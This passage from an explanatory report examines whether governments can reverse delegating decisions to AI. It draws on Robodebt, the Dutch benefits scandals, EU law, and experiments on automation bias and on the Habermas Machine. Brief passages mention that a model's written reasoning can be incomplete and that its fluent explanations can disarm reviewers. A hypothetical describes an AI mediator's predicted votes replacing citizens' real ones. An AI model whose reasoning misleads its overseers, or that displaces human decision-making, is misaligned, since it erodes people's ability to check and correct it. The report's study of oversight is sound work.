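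The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted the warning. By early March it did not mention averaging, claimed that no legislation was necessary, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the submission.

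By December 2016 the press was reporting many cases of false debts. Ministers defended the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no supporting statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled him. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics.

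Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department did not act on the draft or ask for a final version.

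Two lawsuits ended the practice. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. But it asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for advice, and he concluded that September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato in the other lawsuit, the government then conceded that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful.

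A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The New Daily (2023) quotes a minister's figure of 433,000 victims, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 people affected. The larger figures presumably include people who received a debt notice but never paid.

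Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time, and its calculation was simple enough for a school pupil to check, so they did not lose control of it in the sense that matters for gradual disempowerment. The people and institutions that should have made them stop failed to do so. Niu's description of Robodebt as harm that built up quietly fits only the beginning. Newspapers reported the false debts within months of the full launch, and the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years.

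### Risk scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also involved false accusations, but software played a smaller part in it. The tax authority pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. For more than a decade, it demanded that many parents repay a whole year's benefit over minor mistakes, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, often owing tens of thousands of euros.

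From 2013 a statistical model scored applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. But people made the ruinous decisions, based on a harsh interpretation of the law that the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019.

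As in Australia, an early warning came from inside, when a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote in 2017 that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same parents that year. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, two members of parliament and a lawyer for the parents kept pressing for answers. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned the following month. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, although deciding who qualified took years.

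A court stopped another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), without requiring proof that it had falsely accused anyone. SyRI applied risk models to personal data from many public databases and produced "risk alerts" about possible fraud (Asser Institute, 2020). Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two private individuals challenged the legislation behind it. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (court summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

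The court objected particularly to SyRI's secrecy. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so people could not find out why SyRI might flag them. The government told the court that SyRI only compared existing records, but the judges could not check this. Privacy First, one of the claimants, notes that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal. The judgment applied only to this legislation, so parliament could still pass another law with better safeguards.

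### Why governments could withdraw these systems

Stopping Robodebt or SyRI did not interrupt any service that people relied on. If Human Services sent no debt letters, pensioners and students still received their money. In the invented benefits office, by contrast, 600 people a day would be waiting for a decision if the minister cancelled the contract. The Dutch tax authority had to keep paying childcare benefit, but it could do so without scoring applications for risk. A system that finds extra work for the state, such as possible debts or suspects, is usually easier to abandon than one that does work the state must finish every day.

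Human Services also still had people who could do the work. Its officers had reviewed files by hand until shortly before the launch, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. Robodebt never produced the promised savings. These failures made it easier to reverse, because the department still relied on staff and had little money to lose by ending the scheme.

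Robodebt's victims were easy to identify because each debt had a name and an amount attached. Journalists could report their stories, lawyers could represent them, and the government eventually had a list of people to repay. Some other harms leave no such record. If an AI system drafted rules that set a housing allowance slightly too low for large families, every family would receive exactly what the rules provided, so none would have a mistaken letter to show a lawyer.

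The courts had to be able to rule on the method as well as the individual debt. The tribunal corrected individual debts without changing the practice, and Human Services tried to avoid a general ruling by cancelling Masterton's debt. A government that expects to lose can cancel debts this way many times, since a person whose debt is gone has less reason to continue the case. Amato's case reached the Federal Court with the help of free legal representation. Many people with a $2,754 debt could not have paid for a lawyer themselves.

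Finding out what had happened under Robodebt took longer than stopping it. The Royal Commission began only after a change of government in 2022. Its budget was about $30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and it heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. Emails and memos between officials made it possible to work out who had known what. An inquiry into an AI system would depend more on logs, which may not have been kept.

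### Failures that stay hidden

Australia had a larger problem with welfare debts than Robodebt, but hardly anyone noticed it. When officials could not tell on which days a person had earned their wages, they unlawfully spread the money over two or more benefit fortnights. Klapdor's *Miscalculation* distinguishes this practice, called income apportionment, from Robodebt, which averaged tax office data. The government has traced income apportionment back to at least 1991 but cannot say why it began. The practice may affect 5.3 million debts worth $4.3 billion, held by 2.9 million people.

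In Klapdor's illustration, the method wrongly creates a debt of $62.70 over four weeks. Someone who had worked irregular shifts might easily accept such a figure, but Amato could see at once that hers was wrong. Agencies recognised the problem only after questions in the Senate in 2020 and tribunal decisions in early 2021, and the public learned of it in 2023.

By then it was too late to correct most of the debts individually. Officials could recalculate only a small share of the old cases they sampled. In 2025 the government announced payments of up to $600 to people with affected debts from 2003 to 2020. In 2026 the courts were still settling how to count such income. *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (The Lawyer Magazine, 2026) reports that year's High Court ruling on a grocery worker whose payslips did not show which days he had worked.

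Scandals are a biased source of evidence about whether delegation can be reversed. Researchers learn most about systems that fail conspicuously, and these are often the easiest to withdraw. Suppose 100 agencies automate a service. In 20 of them, the software fails badly within three years, while experienced staff are still there, and all 20 go back to the old method. In the other 80, the software works well and the agencies let their staff go. Researchers who studied only the 20 withdrawals would conclude that agencies can always reverse automation. They would miss the agencies that had come to depend on the software, because none of those had tried to withdraw it.

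Selection also distorts the evidence against automation. Newspapers rarely report that a computer paid 100,000 people correctly, so a collection of scandals exaggerates how often software fails. An agency with a good system may have no reason to withdraw it, and depending on it may do no harm for decades. But a new government may want a different policy, the supplier may raise its prices, or the system may become unreliable as circumstances change. The agency would then need to take the work back for the first time, perhaps with nobody left who had done it by hand.

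Computer outages could provide better evidence because they affect good systems as well as bad ones. Researchers could measure how many claims each agency decided on the first day without its software and how many on the tenth. Planned exercises would be better still, because an agency could run one before it became dependent on the software. Robodebt already gives some reason for concern. It took five years to stop, even though its error was elementary, its victims were identifiable, the press was free and staff could do the work. Most of these advantages could be missing when a government tries to withdraw a more capable system.

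### Opening the rules to outsiders

Several recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would have made Robodebt easier to challenge. It recommends that departments tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions and how the process works, provide a clear route to review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommends that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit these systems, and that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare decisions so that one person's successful appeal can help people who appeal later.

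Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt before it billed anyone, since a welfare lawyer could have recognised the flaw within minutes. Publication works less well for a modern AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical values that no expert can simply read. An auditor would need to run test cases and compare the model's answers with correct decisions. Public scrutiny of this kind protects people's ability to assess and contest a system's decisions, but it does not stop an agency from losing the staff who could take over from the system.

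### What European law prevents

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers decisions made by simple arithmetic as well as by AI, so a European Robodebt could have fallen under it. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

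This protects people's ability to contest decisions, because an organisation cannot leave them with only a machine to appeal to. The exception for laws gives governments much more freedom, however. A parliament can authorise fully automated benefit decisions as long as it includes safeguards. Article 22 therefore makes a legislature choose openly, but does not prevent it from delegating too much.

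Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might try to escape it by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. In the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to banks. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her poor score, and the German court had found that such a score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the credit agency could deny making the decision.

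The SCHUFA ruling could matter a great deal for offices where people sign what software has decided. If the five officials in the invented benefits office accepted 99 per cent of the recommendations, a claimant could argue that the system makes the real decision. The claimant would first need the office's figures, and even then a high rate of agreement would not prove the point, because the recommendations might be good. The case also concerned a private credit agency, so courts still have to work out how far its reasoning applies to governments.

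Neither Article 22 nor the ruling protects people against AI-written rules. If a system drafts a table of allowances and parliament enacts it, the system has made no decision about any particular person. Officials could then comply with Article 22 by applying every entry in the table by hand, even though the system had set the policy.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,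 training and authority.

If agencies follow it properly, Article 14 protects the ability to assess a system and the practical power to overrule it. It does not set how many minutes a reviewer gets for each case, and whether reviewers actually correct AI has to be tested in experiments. A stop button helps only if the agency can manage without the system, which the hypothetical benefits office could not.

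The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act probably would not cover Robodebt. Its list of high-risk uses does not include drafting legislation, the use most likely to affect who sets policy. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as public benefits, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Governments that deploy AI in the meantime may depend on it by the time the duties apply.

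### Borrowing from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies with more expertise than their own. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, which governs such agencies, for rules about what people may delegate to AI. It focuses on using AI to govern AI, such as proposing the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. Much of it would also apply to the use of AI in a benefits office or a ministry.

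American law limits what Congress may delegate. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must speak clearly if it wants the agency to settle major questions. Caputo suggests giving AI similarly narrow tasks and reserving some decisions, such as the military use of autonomous systems, for people or for AI under close human direction. A ministry could let an AI system calculate allowances under criteria set by parliament but not let it change the criteria. This would address the step from deciding cases to writing rules.

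The limit depends on the people who enforce it. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle only in 1935, and has since accepted very broad instructions. A legislature could tell an AI system to set allowances "fairly and affordably" and leave it almost every important choice. Someone must also decide which questions are major, and a ministry that has lost its policy staff may ask the AI system to decide.

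Other rules deal with an overseer's lack of expertise. Judges may not know whether a pollution limit is scientifically right, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification invented afterwards. Caputo would also require AI systems to give reasons and follow set procedures. Such a rule is meant to exclude later justifications like the one officials gave the Ombudsman about Robodebt in 2017. But the Ombudsman had asked for reasons and received false ones, so the rule also requires someone who can compare the stated reasons with the record.

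This may be easier or harder with AI than with officials. Caputo hopes that *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a model) and monitoring of the model's written reasoning could reveal more about its motives than courts can learn about those of a human agency. An auditor can also run the same model on a thousand slightly different cases, a test no official would agree to. But a model's written reasoning can be incomplete, and a fluent explanation could make a reviewer less suspicious.

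Caputo also recommends letting the public comment on proposed rules, as American agencies usually must, partly because the people affected know things the agency does not. Human Services consulted no outside welfare groups when it designed Robodebt. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, identified the main flaws in a letter to the minister in December 2016, after the department had begun sending 20,000 letters a week. A comment period might have brought the same objections before anyone received a false debt. It would have helped only if officials had been willing to listen, and the 2014 legal advice suggests that some were not.

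Caputo makes a fair case that delegation can improve government. A legislature that tried to decide every technical question itself would do it badly, and an error in software may be easier to correct than a habit shared by thousands of officials. The Australian cases give some support to the second point, since one announcement stopped Robodebt's averaging, while income apportionment continued for about three decades.

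When an American court finds that an agency has acted unlawfully, it often sends the matter back for the agency to decide again. This remedy depends on the agency still having people who can decide differently. If officials can only run the same AI system with a new instruction, the new decision may be the same as the old one, only better written. Neither the European rules nor Caputo's proposal requires an agency to keep the ability to work without the system, so dependence on the system remains the largest gap in the legal limits.

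Financial regulation gives lawmakers a partial model. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A similar rule for governments could require an agency to show each year that it can move a service to another supplier, and that its own staff can still decide the most urgent cases for a week without AI. The agency would have to pay those staff every year, even though it would not need them in most years.

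## Controlled experiments: how citizens and reviewing officials respond to AI decisions

The legal rules on human oversight assume that officials will correct an AI system when it is wrong, and the claim about a voluntary surrender of control assumes that citizens will go along with AI, at least while it serves them well. Researchers have tested versions of both assumptions in controlled experiments. They give randomly chosen groups slightly different information, such as the same advice presented as coming from a computer or from a human expert, and compare what people then say or do. Because the groups are random, a large difference between them probably comes from the information, which an ordinary opinion poll cannot establish. But most of these experiments take minutes and concern invented decisions, which seriously limits their use in testing a claim about decades.

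### Reading about AI in government

Wuttke and colleagues tested their principal-agent account of AI in government on 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. They registered their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data, which made it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

Each participant read three short texts, one each about tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Every text asked them to imagine that the service worked in a certain way in their country, and they saw one of five versions, chosen at random. The first described human officials doing the work. The second described AI speeding up the work and bringing other benefits, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions. The other three repeated those benefits and added a paragraph about problems with dependency, contestability or assessability.

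After each text, participants rated their agreement with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control, such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
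| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, plus poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, plus poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The purely favourable text therefore made people trust the government more but feel that they had less control over it. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI may feel alien because it is impersonal, however well it works. Their own pre-test, with 301 other people, supports a plainer explanation. Many readers seem to have worked out for themselves that a state which hands its routine work to AI will come to need it. When asked whether the government could still function effectively without AI, people who had read only about the benefits were 0.81 points more inclined to say no than people who had read about human officials. The explicit warning about dependency produced a difference of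 1.57 points, so the favourable text had about half the warning's effect.

Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about as much as now. After reading the text on human officials, 45.4 per cent wanted more, but only 23 per cent did after the favourable AI text, perhaps because the system it described already seemed to be enough. After reading one of the warnings, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted less. The paper's totals imply that just over a fifth of answers from people who had read no warning called for less.

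The working paper gives 45.4 per cent both as the share of people who wanted more AI after reading about human officials and as the share who felt a lack of control after reading the same text. The share who felt a lack of control rose to 81.6 per cent after the dependency text. The matching figures could be a coincidence or a copying error. The paper's regression tables imply that about 44 per cent wanted more AI after the text on human officials, so 45.4 per cent is at least roughly right for that measure.

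### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues use their results to support their idea of "failure by success", in which public trust follows the same path as control. Early improvements raise trust, but it falls below its starting level once people learn that officials can no longer check the system or do without it. Because future citizens can't be surveyed, the researchers gave today's citizens information that future ones might have. Trust was half a point higher when participants learned about the improvements, and about a point lower than that when they also learned about the loss of control.

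These results partly ease the worry that people will comfortably surrender control, because people who learn about dependency object to it, even when they have just read about the benefits. But the dependency text on tax describes an authority that has already dismissed many of its auditors and could hardly return to human procedures. If the public first objects at that point, it can elect a government that promises less AI, but that government would need years to train new auditors. Public opinion could prevent the problem only if someone warned people while the auditors were still employed, when the dependency would only be a prediction.

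The wording of the warnings probably explains much of the size of the effect. In the tax version, the AI has made systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, and nobody left at the authority can find the cause. The text on contestability calls the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Most people would lose trust in any office that fitted this description, even one without computers. No group in the experiment read about a human-run service that had failed in a similar way, such as a tax office that had outsourced its work and then lost its own experts. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot separate a reaction to AI from a reaction to bad administration. The three warnings also had nearly the same effect, although they described quite different faults, which suggests that readers were responding partly to bad news in general.

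The text about human officials is also slanted. It describes late tax refunds, welfare applicants who wait four to six weeks, and tired or biased judges who treat similar defendants differently. The half-point rise in trust therefore shows that people prefer an AI service that works well to a human one that works badly. This preference is sensible, but it is little evidence of how they would compare AI with a human service that had enough staff.

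The results for welfare differ a little from those for tax and bail. The favourable text raised trust by 0.67 points for welfare and by about 0.4 for the other two. All three warnings clearly lowered trust for tax and bail, but for welfare the warnings about dependency and contestability lowered it by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, too little to rule out chance. The favourable text's effect on the sense of lost control was also weakest for welfare, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Wuttke and colleagues describe their findings as robust across all three areas, which is somewhat too strong given the welfare results.

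The welfare text described the most tangible improvement, with decisions that often took less than a day instead of weeks. People may forgive more when a service gives them something they badly need. The claim about surrender involves a similar exchange of control for benefits, so this possibility deserves a larger test than one part of one experiment.

### Six minutes and ten years

The median participant finished the whole survey in six and a half minutes, for 90 pence. Reading a paragraph about a hypothetical benefit is very different from receiving the right payment on the right day for ten years. Long experience might make people less worried, because a warning that alarms a new reader may sound far-fetched to someone whose claims have always gone through. It might also make them more worried, because over ten years most people would hear of a friend or relative whom the system had treated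 badly. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

The participants also gave up nothing by asking for less AI. A real claimant who got her wish might have to wait six weeks for a decision again, and a taxpayer might have to pay for more officials. To measure how much people value control, researchers could ask some participants whether they would accept a two-week wait to have a caseworker read the file, and ask others about a six-week wait. If support fell sharply as the wait grew, the large majorities for less AI would be weak evidence of how people would vote.

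Some researchers have started to have participants use a system instead of reading about one. Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, had 43 people use a public-service kiosk in a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person behind the scenes plays the part of the machine. Using the kiosk is closer to dealing with a real office than reading a description is, but 43 people are too few to reveal modest differences in opinion.

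A government could run a much better experiment at little extra cost, because it rarely introduces a new system everywhere on the same day. Suppose it has 60 benefits offices and draws lots to decide which 30 get an AI system first. Researchers could survey claimants at all 60 offices every year, and in the third year tell half of the claimants how many caseworkers the AI offices still had. They could then see whether people who had lived with the system reacted less strongly to this information than people who had not. The experiment would end when the other 30 offices adopted the system, so it could show the effect of a few good years but not of a generation.

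### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Citizens can only object to failures that someone finds, and governments mostly rely on officials to find them. Automation bias can lead these officials to miss problems the software didn't flag or to follow its incorrect advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a system's advice even when they have good evidence that it is more accurate than human judgement. A reviewer who tries to avoid only one of these biases can easily develop the other.

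Suppose a system decides 95 of every 100 claims correctly. One reviewer approves everything, so 95 of her decisions are right. A second reviewer corrects three of the five errors but wrongly overturns four good decisions, so 94 of hers are right. Then the housing market changes, and the system gets only 80 claims right. The first reviewer also falls to 80, but the second gets about 89 right if she keeps catching errors and overturning good decisions at the same rates. Independent review may therefore slightly reduce accuracy while the system works well, but it is most valuable when the system gets worse, so an agency that evaluated its reviewers only while the system was working well might conclude that it did not need them.

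*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use algorithmic advice in the public sector. In the first, 605 people assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

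The second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. Again, it made no clear difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

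The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to the people who would review AI decisions in practice. They also showed no special deference to the algorithm, and they did not show selective adherence. The researchers ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no similar survey of civil servants from before the scandal. If they are right, the alertness might fade.

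The finding about automation bias is easy to overinterpret because the experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. A reviewer who defers too readily to both would show no difference between them. For the invented benefits office, the number of wrong decisions its five officials send out matters far more than whether they would trust an experienced colleague as much as they trust the software.

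Selective adherence could make human review harmful in a way that an agency's totals would hide. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 50 applicants from the majority population and 50 from a minority, and a reviewer corrects 40 of the first 50 refusals but only 10 of the second. The agency can report that she caught half of all the errors, although her review has left four times as many wrongly refused applicants in the minority as in the majority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's law names, even though the people who oversee AI are likely to have others.

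### What makes a reviewer more alert

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* has some of the most encouraging evidence about reviewers. Staff on an American child-protection hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The wrong scores were not assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be, but it comes from real decisions staff made in their ordinary work.

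The hotline staff could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records, and the caseworkers in the benefits office had similar independent evidence when they still read the files. After the move to sign-off, the reviewers had only the system's summary, which would probably look just as convincing when it was wrong. An agency that wants its reviewers to catch errors should therefore give them some evidence that has not passed through the system.

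The paper's survey of earlier research also finds that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to justify one's decisions to other people reduces it. Reviewers at the benefits office are under time pressure, with only four minutes per claim. The office could make them accountable by tracing each successful appeal to the person who signed the letter. But this would work only if claimants appealed, and reviewers who feared blame might follow the software because that is the easiest decision to defend.

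The effort of disagreeing with an AI also affects how well people review its suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. The Ming emperors had a similar problem, since approving their secretariat's draft replies took less effort than rewriting them. Agencies could narrow this gap in effort by asking reviewers to write a sentence of reasons for approvals too, at least in a random sample of cases. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it.

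Training officials to use AI may help less than governments expect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off only among people who knew a lot. A short course could therefore move an official from mild distrust of AI to overreliance on it. The United Arab Emirates would benefit from testing whether the federal employees it trains can spot wrong answers as well as use the tools.

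The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by a large international group of experts, finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. There is no general rate at which people approve AI decisions without scrutiny, and an agency cannot safely use a figure from radiology to predict what its own reviewers will do.

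### When the advice is a written argument

Most of this evidence concerns scores, labels or simple recommendations, but governments are now buying systems that produce prose. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that over-reliance on language models is harder to measure than over-reliance on older tools, because the models hold conversations, write complex text and serve many purposes. Their fluency may also make them more persuasive.

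Researchers can easily count how often an official follows a wrong risk score. Measuring how far she defers to a five-page draft regulation is harder. She might correct the grammar, change two definitions and leave a third that mistakenly excludes thousands of people. Her many edits would look like careful review, and she might believe that the policy was her own. The most serious error could also be an omission, and people are generally worse at noticing what is missing from a document than what is wrong with it.

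An agency could measure this by planting errors. If a separate team inserted a known mistake into six of the benefits office's 600 claims each day, it would have 120 test cases after 20 working days. If the reviewers caught 60 of them, the agency could estimate that they catch about half of all such mistakes, give or take nine percentage points. The team would have to stop the false letters before they went out. Reviewers would soon know that tests were happening, which might make them more careful, and that would be welcome as long as the tests continued.

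Planted errors work less well for rule-making, because an agency can only plant mistakes that it already understands. For a draft law, it might be better to have two groups of officials work on the same problem, one with the AI draft and one without, and compare what each group noticed. If the officials with the draft were faster but always chose one of its options, the agency would know what it had given up for the speed. This comparison requires some officials who can still write a law from scratch.

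### An AI that helps people agree

AI could also give citizens more influence over government. The best-known experiments on this tested the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, reports the results from 5,734 British participants.

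People worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short private opinion. A language model used these opinions to write many candidate group statements, and another model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings in a simulated election to pick the best statements. Participants then ranked the chosen statements, wrote criticisms of the winner and ranked a set of revised versions. In 64 to 68 per cent of their final choices, participants preferred the revised statement to the original.

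People might prefer a revised statement only because they had worked on it. To check this, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 50 groups, in which participants compared revisions that used their criticisms with revisions that ignored them. Participants preferred the revisions that used their criticisms, so the system was evidently responding to what they wrote.

In another experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and chose the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The advantage was clear but modest, and the competition was not especially strong. The mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers had chosen at random, trained and offered a bonus for popular statements. They could not revise their statements after hearing criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing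 the majority's view, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements gave a fair summary or included the minority's view.

Groups also became less divided after using the machine, but not after simply exchanging opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and if one person then joins the majority, the score rises to 60. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, agreement also rose in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population. Support for the majority's position grew during these discussions, but the agreement score doesn't show whether dissenters were persuaded or just grew tired of resisting.

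### The AI penalty

Many of the British participants liked their group statements even though they knew an algorithm had written them. Germans who only read about such arrangements were less keen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people selected to match the German population on age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three randomly chosen tasks were performed by AI and the other three by humans.

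People were less interested in taking part when AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". Interest in taking part averaged 3.95 across all answers, and AI lowered it by a small amount, 0.30, or about 15 per cent of a standard deviation. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised and organised arguments, as the Habermas Machine does. They rated AI about as highly as humans for checking facts, a task for which the researchers thought AI less suitable.

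People who expected AI to benefit society, or who saw little risk in it, showed little or no penalty. Experience of using AI made little difference. The penalty to people's interest was only 0.03 smaller for each additional point on the scale of how often they used AI, so even a five-point difference would offset just half of it. Experience made no detectable difference to how they rated the quality of the discussion. These figures compare different people at one time, so they don't measure how anyone changes after years of use. But they give no strong reason to expect that familiarity alone would remove the public's doubts.

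The British and German results can both be true, because the people in the British studies had agreed to take part and then saw the system work, while the Germans were deciding whether they would want to join. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry that people who distrust AI may stay away at this earlier stage and leave the discussion to those who like it.

This would matter most when the discussion is about AI itself. Imagine that a government invites 1,000 people to an AI-moderated assembly on whether to automate welfare decisions, and that half of them favour AI. If 10 per cent of its supporters accept but 7 per cent of the sceptics do, the assembly will have 50 supporters and 35 sceptics. Supporters would make up 59 per cent of a meeting meant to represent an evenly divided public. The government could correct for this by selecting members partly on their attitudes to AI, or by offering human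 moderators to those who prefer them.

### Why helping people agree is different from deciding for them

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments supply the opinions, rank the resulting statements and can reject all of them without consequence, so the system does not govern them. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes this approach as keeping human decision-making central, which is accurate for the experiments. When an AI system refuses a claimant a benefit, the refusal takes effect whether or not she agrees with it, and the official who approved it does not share her loss of income.

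The two tasks also have different standards of success. A statement of common ground is good largely because the group endorses it, so asking the participants is an appropriate test. A tax bill is correct if it follows the law and the facts, and a taxpayer's approval is poor evidence of either, since some people would approve a bill that was too low. The Habermas Machine's good results and the AI penalty are therefore both very weak evidence about whether AI should decide tax cases.

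A mediator can still have considerable influence because it chooses which options people see, as an AI system does when it prepares an official's briefing. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that biases in the AI had caused the changes in participants' views, but this was a research system whose makers wanted to avoid bias. A government that used its own mediator in debates about its own policies would have less reason to avoid it. Groups could protect themselves by using mediators from different suppliers and keeping the right to write their own statement.

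The machine's design also suggests how a government could gradually go from using it to mediate to letting it decide. The system already predicts how each person will rank the statements and holds a simulated election, which in the experiments was followed by a real vote. Suppose an overworked ministry found that the predicted winner matched the real one nine times out of ten, and decided to save time by skipping the vote on minor questions. Citizens would still give their opinions and the software would work exactly as before, but nobody could reject the result.

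## Surveys and votes: how many people say they would let AI govern

Depending on the survey, between about 4 and 75 per cent of people say they would let AI govern. Much of this range comes from differences in the questions, since some pollsters asked about giving AI a few seats in parliament and others asked who should have the final say on a prisoner's parole. They also surveyed very different groups of people, so a single figure means little unless readers know the question and who answered it.

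### Europeans and their parliaments

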